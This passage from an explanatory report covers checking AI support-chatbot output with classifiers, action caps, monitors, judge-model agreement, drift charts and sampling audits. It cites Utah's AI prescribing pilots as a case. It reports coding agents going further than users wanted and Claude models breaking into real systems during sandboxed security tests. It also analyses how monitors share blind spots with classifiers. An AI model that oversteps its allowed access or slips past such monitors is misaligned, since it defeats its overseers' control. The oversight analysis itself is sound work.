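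Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

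By August 2026, users were approving 97% of the individual actions that Claude proposed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

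Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People stopped only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

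The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works. Still, more motivated users would have to do several times better to match the classifier. In a separate adversarial test with the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

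Anthropic made the automatic mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The mode returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A single false alarm does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. A support firm could likewise reduce the harm from its own false alarms by letting the model try again before a reply is escalated.

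### Fixed limits on actions

A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous actions still misses 11%, and its catch rate doesn't limit how much damage those actions do. A fixed limit can guarantee a maximum if ordinary software enforces it outside the model. For example, a payment system can block any automatic refund above $100, regardless of what the chatbot writes or how safe the classifier rates the refund.

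Suppose 1% of the invented firm's 20,000 monthly refunds are wrong. A classifier that catches 80% of them would stop 160 of the 200, but any of the other 40 could be for thousands of dollars. If each refund were capped at $100, all 200 could cost at most $20,000, even if the classifier caught none. The firm also needs a limit on the total paid each day, because a fault in the model could multiply the number of wrong refunds. A person can review any refund that would exceed either limit.

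Fixed limits suit actions because an action reaches the firm's software as a few exact values, such as an order number, an amount and a destination account. The software can check that the order exists, that it was placed within the past 14 days and that the refund is no larger than the price paid. These checks need no training examples or threshold to tune, and they always give the same result for the same values. A written reply has no such values to check, so the firm has to estimate whether it is wrong.

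Identity checks work the same way. Before a chatbot changes an email address or sends money to a new account, a separate login system can require proof that the person is the account holder. The model should not be able to waive this requirement, however convincing the conversation is.

A delay helps when the firm can't properly check an action right away. If the shop holds refunds for 24 hours, a reviewer or an automated monitor has time to cancel a mistaken one before the money leaves. The delay has to be longer than the wait for review. *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action by default if nobody can review it while it is still reversible. For support refunds, the firm could extend the hold instead, since a late refund is easier to fix than a mistaken one.

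Some rules that look fixed still depend on a model's judgement. Claude Code's automatic mode has a list of actions it should never approve, such as sending a company's code to an outside service, but the classifier must first recognise that an action belongs on the list. A refund cap doesn't have this weakness, because the payment system only has to compare the refund amount with the cap.

Limits that are too strict create unnecessary reviews. If 30% of legitimate refunds exceed $100, a $100 cap sends about 6,000 of them to reviewers each month, at a cost of $3,000. The firm can adjust the cap as it learns which refunds go wrong. But the cap doesn't control what the chatbot says, so a customer may read a message promising her $500 before the cap stops the mistaken refund.

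## Monitoring outputs after they are sent

A refund cap can stop a mistaken payment but can't recall the message that promised it. Automated monitors search sent messages for such mistakes. If they find one soon enough, the firm can correct it and fix the cause before other customers get the same answer. Monitors can work more slowly than a classifier that checks replies before they are sent, and they can use evidence that didn't exist then.

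### What becomes visible later

A monitor can review a finished conversation overnight, whereas a classifier has about a second to score each reply, before the customer responds. Suppose a customer asks about returning faulty headphones and the chatbot quotes the ordinary 14-day limit. The reply matches the returns policy, so a classifier may pass it. If the customer then explains twice more that the headphones are broken, those messages give the monitor much better evidence that the chatbot applied the wrong policy.

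Software can also read far more than people can. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that contact centres traditionally have people check less than 5% of calls. At the prices given earlier, reading a million support conversations would cost about $480 with Anthropic's cheapest model and about $19,000 with Claude Opus 5.5, plus the cost of the model's output.

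A monitor that checks many conversations can find errors by comparing replies. A single reply that gives a 30-day return period looks plausible. But if 200 replies in a week give 30 days and 3,000 give 14, at least one group must be wrong, and a program can detect the conflict without knowing the policy.

Customers' later behaviour can also help reviewers find bad replies. Suppose 30% of the invented firm's customers who receive a serious error get in touch again within a week, compared with 5% of the others. Of the million replies, 3,000 bad ones and 49,500 good ones would lead to a repeat contact. Nearly 6% of the replies in that group are bad, compared with 1% of all replies, so it is a good place to start reading. Like complaints, repeat contacts tend to miss wrong answers that customers believe. The firm can find some of these in its payment records, which show refunds on orders that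 were too old to qualify.

Stored conversations also let a company search again once it knows what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search the company ran after discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because Anthropic had left out the set that contained the fourth. A support firm can guard against such gaps by regularly comparing the number of conversations its monitor reads with the number its chatbot has with customers.

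### Setting up a monitor

A working monitor takes five steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error.
2. Have a language model judge each conversation against those criteria.
3. Compare the model's verdicts with people's.
4. Decide what pattern of flags sets off an alarm.
5. Name a person who can stop the system.

The criteria should be specific enough that two people would apply them the same way. "Was the reply helpful?" is too vague, but "Does the reply give a return period other than 14 days?" has a clear answer. If a model does the judging, requiring it to quote the offending sentence lets a person check its judgment quickly.

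Researchers often measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when errors are rare. If a person flags 1% of replies and a monitor flags none, they agree on 99% of replies, but kappa is 0.

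Graders can agree closely when the criteria are specific. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken-dialogue systems, people and six language models graded responses against criteria written for each task. Over 1,712 grades, the models' kappa with people ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. Broader judgements are harder to agree on. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how well people handled conflict and managed projects in conversation. Even after several rounds of practice, pairs of experts reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64, and a language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

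A judging model's agreement with people should therefore be compared with how well people agree with each other. A kappa of 0.5 is poor on a task where people reach 0.85 with each other, but about as good as a firm can expect where people reach only 0.5. In the second case, rewriting the criteria will probably help more than buying a better model.

To validate the monitor, people label conversations without seeing its verdicts, and the firm calculates a catch rate and a false alarm rate for each criterion. A random sample of 1,000 of the invented firm's replies would contain only about 10 serious errors, so the firm should add known errors from complaints and some that it plants itself to help measure the catch rate. To estimate the error rate from the monitor's flags, the firm must correct the estimate using human labels from a random sample.

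### How models compare with people

Few published studies test AI judges on live customer service. One is *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which used 522 cases at Airbnb. An AI had summarised each case for support staff. GPT-4o and human annotators judged the summaries by the same yes-or-no criteria. Humans reviewed each summary three times, and the majority verdict counted. An expert auditor supplied the correct answers.

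| Fault in the summary | Model's catch rate | People's catch rate | Model's precision | People's precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves out the customer's issue | 59% | 63% | 94% | 65% |
| Leaves out a promise by staff | 58% | 33% | 39% | 33% |
| Contains an untrue statement | 73% | 46% | 41% | 33% |

The model did about as well as people on the first fault and better on the other two, and it worked about 15 times as fast. But judging from the rates, the auditor found only about 27, 12 and 22 cases of the three faults, so a few different verdicts could change the comparison. The model's 58% for missing promises probably means it caught 7 of 12. The model and the people were both 96.5% accurate on that criterion, but approving every summary would have been about 97% accurate.

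An AI judge that scores close to people on one criterion may not do so on another. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three trained annotators on 242 retail and telecom conversations. The models' average scores were close to the annotators' for how efficiently the AI agent used its turns, but about twice as high for the customer's experience. In the telecom conversations, the annotators' average scores on two safety measures, including how the agent handled irreversible actions, were three to six times the models'. Singh and colleagues interpret this as the annotators recording far more safety events. All three annotators gave high scores on these measures, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap.

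The study compares averages, and two judges can have the same average while disagreeing about individual conversations. The task was also easier than reviewing live service, because each case came with a version of how the conversation should have gone. Even so, annotators needed roughly 24 to 36 minutes per case. At that pace, labeling all 242 cases would take one person about 120 hours and cost about $3,600 at $30 an hour. A firm with a small budget for human labeling should spend it first on criteria that involve safety or money, where a model's mistakes would do the most harm and where the study found the models' judgments furthest from people's.

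### Shared blind spots

Suppose a classifier and a monitor each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. But the errors the classifier misses may also be harder for the monitor to catch. If the monitor misses 60% of them, 6% of all errors get past both.

An ordinary test of the monitor wouldn't reveal that it tends to miss the same errors as the classifier. In a test with 100 errors, the monitor could miss 6 of the 10 that the classifier missed and only 4 of the 90 that the classifier caught, for an overall catch rate of 90%. The hypothetical firm's classifier lets through 2,000 serious errors a month. A monitor that missed 10% of those would leave 200 undetected, while one that missed 60% would leave 1,200.

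There is good evidence that language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This figure isn't comparable with the 60% in the example, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

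Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own provider. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A model monitoring a support chatbot could approve a false promise for the same reason.

Later work shows how little extra judges can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles comparing a reply with a policy. A standard formula converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

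effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

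Many of Kohli's questions were ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of models was still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to four to six independent judges, so asking a person for a second opinion should usually add more than asking another model.

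Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The example above, in which two checks each miss 10% of errors and both miss the same 6%, has the same correlation, so it is realistic for closely matched models.

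Choosing a very different model helps more than choosing another company's best one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models from different providers. On a second set of 300 pairs, where every model did worse, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a firm shouldn't let them overrule a better judge, but it can use their disagreements to choose conversations for people to read.

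Catalini and colleagues, who warned against using AI to check AI, assume that the errors are highly correlated, and the experiments suggest that they often are. In their model, this leads to false confidence because the share of work that counts as verified can look stable while the outputs drift away from what people wanted. But a monitor with a serious blind spot can still be useful, like the one in the example, which finds 800 of the 2,000 errors that the classifier let through. The false confidence comes from assuming that only 200 errors remain when there are 1,200.

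The judges in these experiments worked only from the text they were given. A monitor with access to order records can discover that a parcel never arrived, however convincing the chatbot's reply is. A fixed rule that compares refunds with purchase dates can catch errors that a language model misses, and so can a customer who writes in again. Access to sources helps less when both checks rely on the same source. If the classifier and the monitor both read a help article with the wrong return period, both will approve the error, so it would be safer to have the monitor consult the original policy.

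To measure how much the monitor's misses overlap with the classifier's, the firm can collect errors that the classifier missed, from complaints, planted errors and human checks, and count how many the monitor catches. Outside assessors can have much less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assesses part of Anthropic's account of the risks from its models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

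### Detecting drift

A monitor can miss many individual errors and still detect drift, a change in how often errors occur. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. The firm plots the share of replies flagged each day and draws two limits around the usual level:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the usual share of flagged replies and n is the number of replies per day. The invented firm sends about 33,333 replies a day. If its monitor usually flags 2% of them, the expected count is about 667 flags a day, with limits of 590 and 743. Chance alone would put the count outside those limits about one day a year.

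Suppose someone enters the wrong return period in a help article, and 67 replies a day repeat it. If the monitor flags 80% of them, the daily total rises to about 719, still within the limits. It would take nearly 100 bad replies a day to set off the alarm. A separate chart for returns works much better. If customers ask 1,000 questions a day about returns, the firm expects 20 flags and the upper limit is 33. The faulty article raises the count to about 72 and sets off the alarm on the first day.

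Real traffic varies more than the formula assumes, because questions change with weekends, sales and product launches. The firm should widen the limits to fit the variation in its past data. It should also investigate unusually low counts, which may mean that the chatbot has improved or that the monitor has stopped working. A new judging model can change the counts even if the replies haven't changed, so before switching, the firm should run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations.

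A chart can't show errors that the monitor never flags. If the monitor relies on the same faulty help article, its line for returns will stay flat. The firm may still notice the problem if it also charts repeat contacts and late refunds.

### Too many alarms

Separate charts catch smaller problems but produce more false alarms. With 100 topics, the firm can expect about eight false alarms a month from chance alone. Flags on individual replies create much more work. Suppose the monitor checks the 972,200 replies that the classifier let through, catches 800 of their 2,000 serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of the good replies. It will produce about 20,200 flags a month, and only 4% of them will mark serious errors.

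Reading all of them would cost about $10,100. If reviewers recognised 70% of the real errors, the firm would pay about $18 per error found, compared with $347 if people read every reply that the classifier passed. Some of those errors will already have done damage, so finding them is worth less than it would have been before the replies were sent. The larger risk is alarm fatigue, in which people who see mostly false alarms stop taking any alarm seriously. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, testers likewise caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

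The firm can reduce the load by interrupting people only for a few kinds of flag, such as dangerous safety advice, and for charts that cross their limits. It can put the rest into a list that groups similar cases, so one person reads five of the 52 daily flags about return periods instead of all of them. If almost every flag under a criterion is false, the firm should rewrite the criterion or drop it.

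An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. If the returns chart crosses its limit on Friday evening and nobody responds until Monday morning, the chatbot would give the wrong return period to about 170 more customers. The firm should name a person on each shift who can switch off automatic answers on a topic without asking the manager responsible for the chatbot's targets. That person needs a fallback, such as a fixed message that quotes the policy and offers to pass the customer to staff. If nobody responds to an alarm within an hour, the software can switch to the fallback by itself. Staff can then correct the article, search the stored conversations for everyone who was promised 30 days, and write to those customers before they return anything.

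## Auditing a sample

After correcting the faulty article, the firm still doesn't know how many other errors its monitor missed. To find out, it needs a sampling audit, in which people also read replies that no software has flagged. An audit can measure the invented firm's error rate for about $24,000 a month, compared with $500,000 for reviewing every reply. Meta uses a similar method to estimate how much rule-breaking content its users see, and call centres have long judged their staff by listening to a few calls.

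### How many replies to check

An audit can mislead through bad luck. If 1% of replies contain a serious error, a random hundred will contain none about 37% of the time and three or more about 8% of the time. Larger samples reduce the role of luck, and a standard formula gives the number of checks a firm needs:

checks = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the error rate the firm expects and d is the margin it will accept on either side. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 in 100 such audits would give an estimate within d of the true rate. To estimate a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points, the firm needs 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002², or about 9,500 checks.

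The formula doesn't include the number of replies the firm sends. That number matters only when the sample is a large part of the total, because fewer replies then remain unread. The table adjusts for this and uses the same 1% error rate and 0.2-point margin.

| Replies a month | Checks needed | Cost of the audit | Cost of reviewing every reply |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | $12,200 | $5,000 |
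| 100,000 | 8,700 | $21,700 | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,400 | $23,500 | $500,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,500 | $23,700 | $5,000,000 |

The audit costs are based on five minutes per reply, or $2.50, because a hurried audit would miss errors and make the firm look better than it is. A one-minute check catches 70% of errors on Lijo's curve and a five-minute check catches more than 99%, although it is unclear how closely people follow that curve. At these prices, a firm that sends 10,000 replies a month would pay more for the audit than for ordinary review, so auditing saves money only at higher volumes.

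Precision is expensive. Halving the margin to 0.1 points quadruples the sample to about 38,000. Rare errors also call for larger samples, because the accuracy of an audit depends on how many errors turn up in it:

margin as a share of the error rate ≈ 2 ÷ √(errors found)

The 9,500 checks should turn up about 95 errors, which gives a margin of about 20%. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.1%, the firm would need about 96,000 checks to find as many errors, and the audit would cost $240,000. With a rate that low, firms usually need to know only that it is below some limit, which takes far fewer checks.

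Software should pick the sample at random. Staff who choose it themselves may avoid long conversations, and a sample of only Monday morning conversations would miss problems that occur at weekends.

### When auditors find nothing

If auditors check n random replies and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n replies is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a higher error rate would very probably have produced at least one error in the sample.

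By this rule, 300 checks with no errors put the error rate below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. An audit that finds no errors in 100 replies shows only that the rate is below 3%, which is three times the hypothetical firm's actual rate. So 100 good replies are very little evidence that the chatbot no longer needs review.

### Auditing what the classifier passed

The invented firm most needs to audit the 972,200 replies that its classifier lets through each month, since nobody reads them before customers do. The firm doesn't know that these replies contain 2,000 serious errors, a rate of about 0.21%.

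Suppose auditors check 1,500 of these replies, at a cost of $3,750. They should expect to find about three errors. If they find exactly three, the firm can estimate the total:

3 ÷ 1,500 × 972,200 = about 1,900 errors

That estimate is close to the true total, but the 95% range runs from roughly 400 to 5,700. This range comes from an exact calculation, because the sample-size formula is unreliable with so few errors. About one such audit in 22 would turn up no errors. The rule of three would then put the total below about 1,900, which is slightly less than the true figure. This would be one of the roughly 5% of cases in which a 95% limit is wrong.

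Even a range that wide can be enough to make a decision. Having people read everything the classifier passed would cost about $486,000. If those replies contained 5,700 errors, reviewers who caught 70% would correct about 4,000 of them, at $122 each. A firm that loses $60 per error can therefore leave those replies unread even in the worst case, but one that loses $200 per error needs a larger sample to decide. It could combine three months of audits, as long as the chatbot and the policies haven't changed. Finding nine errors in 4,500 checks would narrow the range to about 900 to 3,700.

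### Checking more where errors are likelier

Most of those 1,500 checks go to replies that are almost certainly fine. In stratified sampling, the firm divides the replies into groups, called strata, and checks a larger share of the groups where it expects more errors. A monitor's flags are a convenient way to form the groups.

Suppose the firm buys a monitor that catches 60% of the errors the classifier passed, up from 40% in the earlier example, and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. It flags about 20,600 replies, which contain 1,200 errors, and leaves about 951,600 unflagged, which contain the other 800. If auditors check 300 flagged replies and 1,200 unflagged ones, they should find about 17 errors in the first group and one in the second.

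Simply adding these together would be badly wrong. Eighteen errors in 1,500 checks is 1.2%, which would imply about 11,700 errors in total. The firm has to weight each audited reply by dividing 1 by its chance of selection. Each flagged reply in the sample had a 1 in 69 chance of selection, so it stands for 69 replies, and each unflagged one stands for 793:

17 × 69 + 1 × 793 = about 2,000 errors

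The same 1,500 checks now give an estimate whose typical error is about a quarter smaller. Auditors also see 18 mistakes instead of three, which helps them work out what goes wrong. The result still depends heavily on the unflagged group, where finding one more error would add 793 to the estimated total. Weighting can't make up for a group with no chance of selection. If the firm never audits replies in Portuguese, for example, the sample can't show how often they are wrong.

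The firm can also divide replies by topic, but an audit of 9,500 replies gives a precise figure only for the firm as a whole. Measuring ten topics with the same precision would take ten audits of about that size, so the firm should audit only the few topics where it would act on the result.

### Why a monitor can't replace the human sample

The monitor reads all 972,200 replies, so it may seem simpler to count its flags and correct for its known mistakes. The correction is an old one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and derives it from the two sources of flags:

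flagged share = catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The new monitor flags 2.12% of the replies. With its 60% catch rate and 2% false alarm rate, the formula gives an error rate of 0.12 ÷ 58, or 0.21%, which is right. But if the firm believed the false alarm rate was 2.1%, it would calculate an error rate of 0.03%, or about 300 errors instead of 2,000. At 2.2%, the formula would give a negative number of errors.

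The estimate is this fragile because false alarms make up about 94% of the flags. To measure the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the firm would have to label about 75,000 good replies. With about 31,500 careful checks, less than half as many, it could measure the error rate directly to within 0.05 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade other models' work, with both rates estimated from human labels. It also offers a way to choose which examples people label, to make the final range as narrow as possible. The method works much better when errors are common. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the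 others. The correction moved the estimate by less than one percentage point where the model matched about 20% of pairs, but it mattered more where the raw rate was 5% to 8%. The formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

Negative error rates occur in real research too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI recommendation systems suggest items that aren't in the catalogue. For a catalogue of films, one of the two correction rates depended on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero. The AI judge's error rate also varied between catalogues, from 2.3% on films to 21.8% on Amazon products, so a support firm shouldn't measure its monitor on delivery questions and apply the correction to questions about refunds.

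For the same reason, the firm should measure its monitor again when it replaces the chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that anyone who reuses the old rates assumes the judge works equally well on both models' output. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle real transactions and found that a language-model judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. A near-zero flag rate from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare. Where the judge did flag some conversations, the correction suggested a true error rate three to six times the flagged rate, but the paper treats this as a rough illustration because nobody had measured the judge's false alarm rate. It proposes labelling about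 200 examples by hand. That might be enough where errors are common, but it would measure a 2% false alarm rate only to within about two points, which is far too imprecise for the invented firm.

### Combining human and automatic labels

A better use for the monitor is to sharpen the human audit. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, and refined it a year later. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the refined version, which in this report's terms is:

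estimate = error rate in the audit + λ × (flagged share of all replies − flagged share of the audit)

The human audit provides the basic estimate, and the monitor's flags help correct it for an unlucky sample. Suppose auditors find errors in three of 1,500 random replies, or 0.2%. The monitor flags 36 of those replies, or 2.4%, but only 2.12% of all replies. The sample therefore probably contained slightly more errors than usual, and the estimate should come down a little.

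The number λ determines how far the estimate falls, and the method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this monitor, the best value is only about 0.06, because most of its flags are false. The estimate falls from 0.2% to about 0.18%, and its precision improves as much as it would with about 50 more human checks. With a monitor that caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good replies, 1,500 human checks would give about the same precision as 3,600 without a monitor.

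Prediction-powered inference is therefore safer than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it saves little labour unless the monitor is very good. With a poor monitor, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human audit. When errors are as rare as they are at the invented firm, stratified sampling makes better use of the monitor's flags.

### Withdrawing review in stages

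A firm that now reviews every output can use audits to decide when to stop doing so. Factories have long faced the same decision about goods from suppliers. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The best-known rules for changing the amount of inspection come from a US military standard, MIL-STD-105, and its civilian successors.

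Under those rules, a supplier starts on normal inspection. After ten accepted batches in a row, the buyer may move to smaller samples if production is steady. One rejected batch returns the supplier to normal inspection. If two out of five batches fail under normal inspection, the buyer applies a stricter test until five in a row pass. A supplier that keeps failing the stricter test can't deliver anything until it has fixed the cause.

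The invented firm could treat each week's replies about returns as a batch. Auditors check 300 of them, at a cost of $750, and pass the batch if they find no more than two serious errors. Because one pass is weak evidence, the firm stops reviewing every reply on that topic only after ten passes in a row. If the topic's error rate is 0.2%, it has a 98% chance of passing each week and a 79% chance of passing ten times in a row. At an error rate of 1%, it has a 42% chance of passing each week, but less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing ten times in a row.

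The rules for returning to full review matter just as much. If the error rate later rose from 0.2% to 1%, the audit would have about a 90% chance of finding at least two failures in the next five weeks. Five weeks is a long time to send bad replies, so the firm should act sooner if its monitor or customers reveal a problem. It should also return to full review when it changes the model or the policy, because the ten good weeks were evidence about a different system.

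### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is withdrawing review of a medical task in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-authorised pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's appointment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three-stage plan. The table applies the rule of three to each stage, assuming one prescription per patient and no failures. The 500 prescriptions a month in the last row are an illustrative assumption.

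| Stage | What physicians review | Clean reviews | Failure rate below |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | 100 | 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | Every case afterwards, at least weekly | 500 | 0.6% |
| After that | A random 10% each month, if Nolla writes 500 prescriptions | 50 a month | 6% for one month |

The first stage can expose common faults but can't show that the AI fails fewer than one patient in 100. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. Finding no failures in 10,000 cases would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but only for patients like those in the test.

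In the first stage, two physicians approve each prescription and can stop a dangerous one before it harms a patient, so a lack of injuries is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Their rate of agreement with the AI is better evidence about how it would do alone. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. But 100 patients are too few to measure agreement precisely. If physicians disagree with five of the 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

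In the third stage, physicians review 10% of prescriptions, although under the sample-size formula the number of reviews needed depends little on volume. Ten per cent of 500 prescriptions is too few to detect a moderate rise in errors within a month, while 10% of 100,000 is more than Nolla needs. A fixed minimum, such as 300 reviews a month, would be more useful. Physicians will also review every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. This is a form of stratified sampling, so anyone estimating the overall error rate has to count each of those cases once and each case in the 10% sample ten times.

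Utah's earlier pilot, which lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, shows how hard agreement is to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI would meet Nolla's 95% standard on the second figure but not the first.

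The 97% agreement rate is also generous, because second physicians saw only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. Their reviews could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer audit would also give them some of the renewals that the first physician had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

In the pilot, the AI escalated the other 28% of requests, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations were unnecessary. An audit that covers only what the AI approves would miss unnecessary escalations, so a support firm should also sample the replies its classifier holds back.

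Accounts differ on how many cases physicians will review in the next phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. Finding no failures in 1,000 reviews would put the failure rate below 0.3%, while finding none in 100 would put it only below 3%.

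About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. We can't use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from this, because the update doesn't give the number of prescriptions. Physicians were also still authorising every request. The state said it was too early for firm conclusions. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase.

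Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned that a company may change its tool after approval without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Evidence from the first 500 patients would then describe an AI that the company no longer uses. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), partly addresses this by requiring all parties to sign any change to the approved plan. It also allows Nolla to share anonymised data with outside auditors that the state has vetted.

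### What audits miss

Auditors find errors only after customers have received them. If a faulty help article produces 67 bad replies a day, auditors who read 9,500 replies a month would take a day or two to find one. By then, about 100 customers would have the wrong answer, and the auditors might mistake the bad reply for an isolated error.

Very rare disasters almost never appear in a sample. In the earlier example, a $10 million error occurred about once every ten months. Auditors who read about 1% of the replies would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Searches for specific dangers, such as unsafe advice about batteries, and fixed limits on actions protect better against such losses.

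An audit also can't count errors that auditors fail to recognise. The firm can check for this by having two people audit the same replies independently. Suppose each finds 66 errors and 46 of them are the same. Together they have found 86, and a simple formula estimates how many there are in total:

66 × 66 ÷ 46 = about 95

If the two auditors tend to miss the same errors, this estimate will be too low.

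An audit improves the chatbot only if someone acts on the findings. If auditors trace 20 of the 95 errors they found to one help article, correcting it would prevent about 2,100 serious errors a month. The whole audit costs $23,500, so each error prevented in the first month would cost about $11, compared with $71 for reviewing every reply.

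## What happened in content moderation

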